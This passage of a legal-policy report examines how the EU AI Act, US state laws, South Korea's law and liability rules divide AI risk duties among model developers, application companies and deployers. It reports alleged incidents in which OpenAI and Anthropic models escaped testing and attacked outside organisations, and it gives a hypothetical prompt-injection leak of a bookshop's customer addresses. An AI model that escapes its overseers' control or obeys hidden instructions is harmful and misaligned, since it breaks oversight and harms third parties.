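Some deployers, mainly public bodies, lenders and certain insurers, must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. The Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

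Article 50 sets separate transparency duties and divides them in a similar way. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (高, 2026), the provider of an image generator must put a machine-readable mark in its output, while a deployer that publishes a deepfake must visibly label it as one. The provider can mark every image the generator makes, but only the deployer knows which images it will present to the public as real.

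### When a customer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. If the supermarket uses an ordinary office chatbot to rank applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's seller stops being the provider of that system.

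This puts the duties on the company that chose the risky use, but that company may know little about how the chatbot works. The Act already required the original provider to cooperate, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote Article 25(2) to specify how. Where relevant, the original provider must share technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing.

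However, none of this applies if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Suppose helping the supermarket would cost the chatbot's seller €10,000 and save the supermarket €60,000 in testing. Even then, the seller can avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of use. The two companies could still agree on a price for the help, as Coase would expect, but a seller with thousands of customers may not bother to negotiate with one of them. On the other hand, it would be odd to make a seller support a use it had ruled out, and a clear exclusion also warns customers.

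Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model or other parts to set out in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The paragraph has no similar opt-out. It exempts many free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models. It is unclear how a developer would reach a written agreement with everyone who downloads its weights, though a standard licence might be enough.

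### The one-third test

Article 25 concerns AI systems. For companies that modify a general-purpose model, the Commission set a different test in guidelines published in July 2025. A modifier becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier does not know how much computing power the original took, it can set the threshold at one third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk, or one third of 10<sup>23</sup> for other general-purpose models. A modifier that becomes a provider needs to document only its changes.

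The test is easy to apply and leaves out thousands of small companies. The Commission expected few modifications to meet it at first. But computing power is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the risk. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model, so that the threshold for modifiers is 10<sup>25</sup>. Fine-tuning with 1 percent of the original computing power uses 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so a company could do that 33 times without reaching the threshold. As Williams and colleagues noted, fine-tuning usually takes even less computing power than that, and it can remove a model's safeguards.

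The threshold also rises with the size of the original model. A modification that uses 10<sup>25</sup> operations makes a company the provider if the original took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train, but not if the original took 10<sup>26</sup>. The company that modifies the larger, and probably more capable, model therefore does not take on the provider's duties.

Hacker and Holweg's proposal to combine computing power with a structured review of what could go wrong would cover some dangerous changes that take little computing power, but it would also require many more companies to carry out a review. Article 25 already covers some of these changes, since a company that fine-tunes a model to rank job applicants is the provider of a high-risk system however little computing power it used. But someone who strips the safeguards from a model and publishes the result for no particular purpose may fall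 outside both tests.

### Rules for models first, rules for uses later

The duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, so the new duty to share failure modes and test access is delayed too.

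The European Union said the delay was mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament, and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

A company that lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool before December 2027 can generally keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Sellers therefore have a reason to release their tools early and to put off significant design changes, even ones that would make the tools safer.

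The delay has critics on more than one side. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus delayed the requirements without fixing this.

As a result, duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, 28 months before the duties on hiring tools and three years before those on AI in regulated products. Other rules cover uses of AI in the meantime. The Act has banned a few practices since February 2025, its transparency duties began in August 2026, and the EU's laws on data protection, discrimination and medical devices apply whether or not a company uses AI.

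Legislators originally planned a gap of only one year for most high-risk uses and lengthened it because standards and authorities were not ready, so this order does not imply a judgement that model developers are the least-cost avoiders. The delay does suggest that rules for a few developers are easier to set up. Experts wrote the Code of Practice in under a year, while the standards for high-risk systems are still mostly unfinished after more than three. This is evidence about administrative costs, but not about how much harm either set of rules prevents.

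The gap is also an imperfect experiment, because developers sell the same models around the world, companies prepare for rules before they apply, and other laws keep changing. To learn what the rules for uses add, researchers would have to start measuring now, for example by recording how often hiring tools reject qualified applicants, and repeat the measurements after December 2027. Comparing tools covered by the new rules with older, exempt ones might help, although companies that rush to release tools early may not be typical.

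Laufer and colleagues found that a weak safety floor can backfire when it binds only the company adapting the model. The order of the rules avoids this problem. But Article 53 sets hardly any safety floor, so a developer whose model falls below the systemic-risk level could still cut back on safety work when its customers' duties begin.

### A ban that covers both layers

The Omnibus also introduced the ban on AI-made intimate images, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers child sexual abuse material too. It binds both providers and deployers from that date, but in different ways.

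A provider breaks the rule by selling a system intended for such material. It also breaks the rule if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and can produce such material in a foreseeable and repeatable way without significant technical modification. The European Union's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. What counts as reasonable depends on the system and on how the provider releases it, including whether it is open-source. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so someone who uses a poorly protected image generator for holiday pictures does not break it.

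This division of duties is close to what the least-cost avoider principle recommends, because the provider has to take precautions that work for every user, while the deployer is responsible for its own intention, which only it knows. The rule is weakest against people who significantly modify an open-weight model at home, since the provider may not be responsible for what they do.

### How the EU has enforced the Act so far

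Developers had a year to adjust to their duties before the European Commission could penalise them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Office has also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report its developer. Those companies are well placed to notice missing or misleading documentation, though they may hesitate to report a supplier they depend on.

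The first serious test concerns harm that happened before any deployer was involved. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. According to Uuk, its follow-up questions cover how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices since.

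By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape from testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. Nobody downstream could have prevented these breaches. Apart from the organisations under attack, only the developers could have acted, so if the exemption applies, the Act leaves out harm that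 developers are most clearly the right party to prevent.

Supervisors have limited means to check what developers tell them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter, several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example by checking test results and the use of computing power.

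National authorities, which will supervise most providers and deployers of high-risk systems, are further behind. According to a European Parliament briefing, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact would be by March 2026. The deadline was August 2025.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole authority, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. If Google built a hiring tool on its own model, the AI Office would usually supervise the tool. If an independent start-up built the same tool on Google's model, a national authority would supervise it. This means a single supervisor can see the whole chain when one company controls it, but when two companies share the work, the model and the tool have different supervisors, and both the supervisors and the companies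 need to exchange information.

### The United States: developers in some states, decisions in others

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, and its states have regulated different layers. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessment. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

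SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through routes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that evades its developer's control. A biased hiring tool does not meet this definition. The law also lets each developer decide which precautions to take, so it mainly requires developers to follow their own written commitments.

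SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, whether or not they later release them. The AI Act does not clearly require this. No report puts the damage from the summer's breaches near $1 billion, but the duty concerns events like a model escaping from a company's own computers.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It covers large frontier developers, requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AI Law Tracker, a website that follows state legislation, gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits, according to 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見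 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news report on American state laws.

Colorado regulates decisions instead. It passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The replacement, SB 26-189, covers technology that uses personal data to help decide matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care.

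葉 describes a law that divides the duties between the developers and deployers of tools used to make important decisions about people. The developer must tell deployers what the tool is for, its known limits, the kinds of data it was trained on and how to use it properly. The deployer must tell people before it uses the tool to make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it in plain language and describe the tool's role. The person can have wrong data corrected and ask for a meaningful human review.

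If a tool leads to unlawful discrimination, the developer and deployer share responsibility under state law in proportion to their fault, but the developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended. That limit protects developers whose customers ignore their instructions, and probably most developers of general-purpose models, since few of them offer a model specifically for hiring or lending. Individuals cannot sue under SB 26-189. The state's attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 must give companies 60 days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated.

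Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, 11 months before the EU's duties for hiring tools, but it is still unclear how strictly the state will apply it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies need at least 12 months after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office kept the January date but promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber finds this policy too vague to plan around. The privacy organisation EPIC and two consumer and children's groups have asked for stronger rules.

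California has both kinds of law. Its privacy regulations on automated decisions place duties on businesses that use the technology, and they also take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

The federal government could still override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for legislation to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so an override needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, which probably makes an override harder to pass. Late that month, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the date Colorado's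 law takes effect.

### South Korea: credit for the developer's work

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since 22 January 2026, covers both companies that develop AI and companies that use someone else's AI to offer products or services. Developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations must manage safety risks throughout the model's life. For "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, both kinds of company must manage risks, explain results where possible, protect users and keep a person in charge.

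To avoid duplicated work, the decree that implements the law lets a company rely on measures the developer has already taken, unless the company significantly changes how the AI works. The decree thus treats the two companies' precautions as substitutes. This saves money on precautions that only need to be taken once, such as documenting the training data. It makes less sense for human oversight, since a developer cannot supply the person who reviews a particular loan. Penalties are small, at no more than 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

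In these laws, the rules that bind only model developers mostly concern very large harms, while the rules on decisions about individuals also bind the companies that build or use a particular tool. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend roughly this division, with duties placed further downstream when recognising a harm takes more context. The dates below are when each set of duties begins.

| Law | Layer bound | Harm addressed | Date of effect |
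|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of all general-purpose models | Lack of information about models; breaches of copyright | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Large-scale harm to public safety, rights or society | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) |
| EU AI Act, ban on intimate images | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Intimate images without consent; child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
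| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Providers and deployers of systems for hiring, credit and similar uses | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers of systems in products such as medical devices | Mainly harm to health and safety | 2 August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Catastrophic risk | 1 January 2026 |
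| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of automated decision tools | Unexplained, mistaken or discriminatory decisions | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Developers, and companies that build products or services on their AI | Safety risks of very large models; harm from high-impact uses | 22 January 2026 (fines after at least a year) |

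## Does liability put the cost on the party best able to prevent harm?

Liability lets a court look for the least-cost avoider in each accident, after the harm has happened. Unlike a legislator, who has to guess in advance, the court can find out what the developer tested, what the customer changed, and what each could have done about the fault that occurred.

But liability encourages care only as far as a company expects to pay. The company will take a precaution that costs B if

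B < qPL,

where P is the probability of the accident, L is the loss, and q is the share of the loss that the company expects to bear. The Hand formula assumes that q is one. Suppose a precaution costs 30 and would prevent an expected loss of 100. If only one victim in four ever recovers the loss, the company expects to pay 25 and does nothing. Victims may fail to recover because a contract excludes the claim, because they cannot prove which company caused the harm, or because that company has no money left.

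### A failure nobody intended

Curl and Rozenshtein would start by holding developers and application companies responsible for unpredictable failures. Many claims begin with the company the victim dealt with, because it is often the only one she knows. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on wrong advice about fares from the airline's chatbot. The Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The airline was probably also the least-cost avoider, since it knew its fare rules and could have tested the chatbot against them.

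Some legal claims target the supplier of an AI system rather than the business using it. In *Mobley v Workday*, a job applicant sued the supplier of software that employers used to screen candidates. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him proceed with his claim that the supplier had acted as the employers' agent. The decision meant that liability could reach a company able to correct a bias once for many employers, although the court did not find that the software discriminated.

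American courts also have a test for faulty designs that resembles the Hand formula. According to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, influential guidance to judges has favoured this "risk-utility" test since 1998. Courts applying it ask, in effect, whether a safer design would have been worth its cost. Software makers have mostly avoided the test because tort law deals mainly with physical harm and lawyers have struggled to define careful software development.

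The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. As Blycha and colleagues point out, a court judging whether a product is defective considers its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. The Directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not a company's own losses or an unfair rejection by a hiring tool.

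If a component is defective, its maker is liable as well as the maker of the finished product. Suppose an AI assistant writes the wrong dose into a medical note and the error injures a patient. She can claim the whole loss from the assistant's maker or, if the model was defective, from the model's developer. The developer is not liable if the defect came from the design of the assistant. The patient therefore does not have to work out which company was the least-cost avoider. The two companies, which have the technical records, can argue about that afterwards.

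The clinic falls outside the Directive because it did not make any part of the product, so a claim against it depends on national law. If the clinic was careless too, the makers still owe the patient the full amount and have to pursue the clinic for its share. This protects the patient, but it is an indirect way to put the cost on the clinic, which could often have prevented the error most cheaply. The European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI, including by deployers, but withdrew it in 2025.

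### A user who breaks the law

For deliberate misuse, Curl and Rozenshtein would start by holding the end user liable. Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar argument about securities violations, including accidental ones. He opposes the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a US Senate bill from when Gary Gensler chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. The bill would make AI providers liable when people use their tools to violate securities law, unless the providers took reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

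Solowey argues that a broker or investment adviser using a general-purpose model can avoid violations more cheaply than the model's developer, because the firm already has a compliance team. He thinks an individual user usually can too, because legal advice about one known activity costs less than a programme that guards against every possible violation.

The argument about firms is convincing. A broker knows its clients, its trades and what it has told investors, and the developer knows almost none of this. The argument about individuals compares one person's cost with the developer's cost for everyone. If advice costs $2,000 per person and the developer's programme costs $20 million, the programme is cheaper if more than 10,000 people would otherwise need advice, provided it works as well. It probably would not work as well for violations that depend on private facts, but it might for a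 blatant request, such as one for a thousand fake posts to push up a share price, and the person making that request won't consult a lawyer.

Solowey also points out that private fraud claims under the main federal securities statute require an intent to deceive, while the bill would treat the AI provider as having the necessary state of mind. Intent requirements partly reflect who could have avoided the harm. He concedes that having one clearly liable party could make the legal system cheaper to run, but he worries that plaintiffs would then pursue the developer, which has more money, and that developers would regularly pay for their users' violations. The bill's exception for reasonable steps would limit this, though he notes that Gensler interpreted the bill as imposing strict liability.

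### Content that is harmful in any context

For material such as sexual images of children, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest joint and several liability. Suppose a victim loses $300,000, and a court assigns 50 percent of the responsibility to an app, 30 percent to the model's developer and 20 percent to a social network. If the app's owner has disappeared and each party owes only its own share, she recovers $150,000. With joint and several liability, she can recover the full $300,000 from the developer, which then claims a contribution from the network. If the two split the app's half in proportion to their own shares, the developer ends up paying $180,000 and the network $120,000.

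A developer that may have to pay for harm caused by others has a reason to make its model refuse more requests. For this material, the extra refusals do little harm because almost nobody has a legitimate use for it. If the same rule applied to questions about medicines, a developer could have to pay for harm it could not have foreseen without facts that only a clinic knew, and its model might stop giving anyone useful answers.

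In the United States, holding the network liable for its share would also require a change in the law, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most claims about what their users post.

### The claim against Google as a supplier

The American case that came closest to testing a supplier's liability concerned Character.AI, an app on which people talk to AI characters, most of them created by other users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, and Google, where both founders had worked before starting Character.AI and to which they had just returned. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had taken his own life at 14, and she blamed his long and intimate conversations with the app's chatbots.

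In one of her claims, Garcia treated Google as the maker of a component. Under the usual American rule, a supplier is responsible if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed money, staff and technology. Google replied that it had not designed or managed the app. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let this claim proceed, along with claims that the app itself was a defective product.

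The rule about components is close to the least-cost avoider principle. A supplier that helps design the finished product can see how people will use it and can ask for changes, while one that only sells a sound part often cannot. But the parties settled (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), so the court never had to decide which kind of supplier Google was. A settlement can pay a family sooner than a trial would, but it produces no finding about who could have prevented the harm, or at what cost.

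In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. The company was under pressure from lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to liability. Still, the company could take this precaution without help from a supplier.

### California's case against OpenAI

*People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns harm from a developer's own testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards during testing, missed signs that agents were escaping, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According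 to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The state claims that OpenAI's conduct and safety assurances violated California's unfair competition law, and that inadequately controlled testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. Neither claim depends on OpenAI having sold a product. The EU's Product Liability Directive, by contrast, would not help Hugging Face, because the models were still experimental and the victim was a company.

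The case is at its earliest stage, and the allegations are untested. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

The complaint argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is partly a claim about fairness, but it also fits the least-cost avoider principle, because OpenAI can secure its own test environment, while otherwise everyone with a computer on the internet would have to prepare for an escape. The saving is smaller than this suggests, because those people need much of the same security against criminals anyway.

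The state is asking for an injunction, penalties and an end to the nuisance. None of these would compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim. An injunction about how OpenAI tests its models would be a rule of conduct for one developer, written by a judge using evidence from one accident.

### Contracts that move the loss

Hyperdimensional describes how software companies disclaim liability in terms that their customers have little or no power to negotiate. Under such terms, a clinic might bear the loss from a fault in the software. If it knows about the fault, it will offer to pay the developer to repair it, as in Coase's bargain, or choose another supplier. If it doesn't, the developer has little reason to repair the fault, even if the repair would cost far less than the loss.

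The EU Directive forbids contract terms that exclude or limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. Companies can still divide the loss among themselves, commonly through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. Hyperdimensional reports that cloud companies routinely indemnify low-risk uses of their services, often from their own funds. It proposes that AI systems negotiate such terms with each customer, so a developer might accept much more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital.

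Leaving the risk with the hospital could work well when the risk comes from how the hospital uses the model. If it comes from a fault in the model, the developer has less incentive to fix the fault, and only the developer can. The proposal would also protect AI companies from tort claims if they take part. The contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but a patient would have no say in the terms the developer and the hospital negotiate.

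### Proving which company caused the harm

When several companies contribute to a product, a victim may be able to prove that one of them caused the harm but not which one. Suppose the evidence gives a 40 percent chance that the fault was in the model, 35 percent that it was in the application, and 25 percent that it was in the clinic's settings. A court that requires each claim to be more likely true than not would reject all three, so nobody would pay. If the court instead divided the loss in these proportions, each party would pay on average for the harm it caused, although in any single case two of the three would pay for someone else's fault.

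Blycha and colleagues doubt that existing legal processes can trace the evidence when AI agents act across several organisations. They propose a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person. The registry would show whom to sue, but not whether that person could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

The EU Directive addresses this problem by changing the burden of proof. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. These rules raise q in the formula, so companies have more reason to take care. They also increase the chance that a company pays for a fault it did not cause, which gives developers and their customers a reason to keep good records.

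### Harms too large to pay for

A company cannot pay out more than it has. If its assets are A, the most it expects to pay is

P × min(L, A).

Suppose an AI developer has assets of $50 billion, and there is a one-in-10,000 chance each year that its model will cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected liability payment is only $5 million, because it can't pay more than its assets. A precaution that costs $20 million a year and removes the risk would be well worth taking, but liability would not give the developer enough financial incentive to take it.

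Managers may respond even less than this calculation suggests. Hyperdimensional argues that they tend to disregard such extreme losses, and concludes that liability alone is only a weak incentive to prevent them. It suggests that collective insurance may eventually help, as in the American nuclear industry, where plant operators buy private insurance and share larger losses among themselves up to a legal limit.

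Insurance can make more money available to victims. It can also encourage care if insurers can check what companies do and charge careless ones more. Without good data on AI accidents, an insurer may not know how much to charge.

A further problem is that one fault in a general-purpose model can cause losses in every product built on it, just as one fix can reach them all. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. If the accidents are independent, an insurer covering them all will pay about $10 million in an average year, and more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. Now suppose all the clinics use the same model, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that a single fault causes the loss at every one of them. The average is still $10 million, but the insurer will pay $1 billion in a year when the fault occurs.

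### What happened to Character.AI

Even ordinary claims can be too large for a small company. Investors valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in the deal that brought the founders back to Google. On 12 October 2026, while facing claims from families and investigations by several states, Character.AI entered Chapter 11, an American bankruptcy process that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself.

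Liability was probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its failure. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays 404 Media's figures from the chief executive's declaration. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have been losing money even without lawsuits.

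Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for Character.ai's platform with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is paying another $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete them around the end of the month.

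The two cash sums come to $44.7 million, while the company's debts exceed $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August, and at that rate would lose another $21 million to $24 million between the filing and the end of December. Lawyers' fees and secured lenders are paid first, and people with injury claims usually share what remains with other ordinary creditors. If, for example, $10 million remained for $100 million in claims, a family with a $5 million judgment would receive $500,000.

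The claims may also not pass to the app's new owner. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asks to sell its assets free and clear of claims to the fullest extent the law allows. Creditors would then seek payment from the sale proceeds rather than from the buyer. The buyer would be responsible for harm it causes in future, and it will not receive the accounts of users under 18. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* that Oregon and other states have asked the bankruptcy court to protect children and consumers.

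A company close to failure has less reason to be careful, because its owners have little left to lose. This gives plaintiffs one reason to sue others besides the company. Garcia sued the founders and Google, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI names its chief executive, Sam Altman.

### When to make the supplier pay

Whether making a supplier liable leads to more care depends on how the law divides the loss. Suppose an application company can spend $6 million to remove a 10 percent chance of a $100 million loss. The precaution is worth taking, because the expected loss is $10 million. The model's developer can pay any claim but cannot take this precaution itself. The table shows what an application company would do if it had assets of $80 million or only $20 million:

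| Who is liable | Company with $80 million | Company with $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Application company only | Expects to pay $8 million, so it takes the precaution | Expects to pay $2 million, so it does not; victims recover $20 million |
| Both, with equal final shares | Expects to pay $5 million, so it does not | Expects to pay $2 million, so it does not; the developer pays $80 million |
| Application company first, developer for any shortfall | Expects to pay $8 million, so it takes the precaution | Expects to pay $2 million, so it does not unless the developer intervenes; the developer pays $80 million |

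Equal shares make the wealthier company less careful, because it can pass half the loss to a developer that could not have prevented it. A court could avoid this by dividing the loss according to fault, so that a company would pay everything if it were the only careless party. But the court would then have to judge correctly how careful each party had been.

If the developer pays only what the application company cannot, the wealthier company keeps its full incentive to take the precaution. With the poorer company, the developer expects to pay $8 million, so it would gain by cutting its price by $6 million in return for the precaution. It could also refuse to sell to companies with few assets and no insurance, but a drawback of the rule is that this would exclude some promising start-ups.

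This depends on the supplier having some control over its customer. According to Character.AI's chief executive, by 2026 the company was adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own foundation models. The developer of an open-weight model often does not know who has downloaded it and cannot take it back from a careless company. Making that developer pay would give victims a solvent defendant, but an app built on the model would become safer only if the developer could improve the model itself.

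A law could instead require the application company to carry insurance. In the example, an insurer covering the full $100 million would have to charge at least $10 million without the precaution but could charge far less with it. Even the company with $20 million would then save money by spending $6 million on the precaution, as long as the insurer could check that it had.

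## How should risk management be divided across the chain?

The companies in the chain have to divide the work of managing risk before an accident leads a court to divide the loss. Someone has to test the model, set an agent's permissions, monitor it in use and warn the other companies when something goes wrong. Writers on AI governance have proposed several criteria for assigning these tasks, but these often lead to different assignments.

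### Criteria that disagree

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, uses four criteria to divide risk management. Under the control criterion, a task goes to whoever designs or runs the relevant part of the system, and under foreseeability, to whoever can anticipate the harm. Under benefit, whoever gains more from the AI carries a larger burden, and under capability, a task goes to whoever has the skills, money and technical access to do it. Staes-Polet (2025), in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on a report written with Amin Oueslati for the non-profit The Future Society, divides the work by expertise, resources and information.

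Suppose a bookshop with four employees downloads a free open-weight model and uses it as an agent to answer customers' emails. A stranger sends an email containing a hidden instruction, and the agent replies with the addresses of 3,000 customers.

| Criterion | Who should have prevented the leak? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Bookshop | It chose what the agent could read and send |
| Foreseeability | Developer | It knows that hidden instructions can fool its model, and the bookshop may not |
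| Benefit | Bookshop | It saves staff time, while the developer gave the model away |
| Capability, or expertise and resources | Developer | It has engineers who can train the model to resist such instructions |
| Information | Both | The developer knows the weakness, and the bookshop knows what the agent can reach |
| Lowest cost | Bookshop, after a warning | It can remove the agent's access to the address list in ten minutes |

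The cheapest solution needs both companies. The developer has to write a short warning, and the bookshop has to read it and change one setting. Neither step is much use without the other, so the two steps are complements.

Teichmann expects the four criteria to work together, and often they do. To keep a high-risk system accurate, for example, the developer trains the model well and discloses its limits, the company that builds the product tests it for the particular use, and the deployer monitors the results. In doubtful cases, Teichmann would ask who controls the feature in question and can fix it. That doesn't settle the bookshop's case, because the shop controls the agent's access but the developer is the one who can improve the model.

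Assigning duties according to control can also excuse a company too easily. Teichmann explains the lighter EU duties for open-source models partly by the developer's loss of control once it has published the weights. But the developer had full control before publication, when it could have filtered the training data or tested how easily others could remove the safeguards. A fair test of control would look at what a company could have done when it made its decisions.

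Who benefits from a precaution is a better guide to who should pay for it than to who should carry it out. For example, a developer can repair a fault that mainly hurts its customers and recover the cost in its prices. But Teichmann gives a good reason for leaving some duties with deployers, who might otherwise use AI recklessly because its provider had certified it.

For agents, Staes-Polet describes a division of risk management in which the work gets more specific along the chain. To identify risks, the model developer maps general routes to harm, the company that builds the agent turns them into specific scenarios, and the deployer may only have to fill in a form. Staes-Polet puts a particular responsibility on developers because of their expertise and resources.

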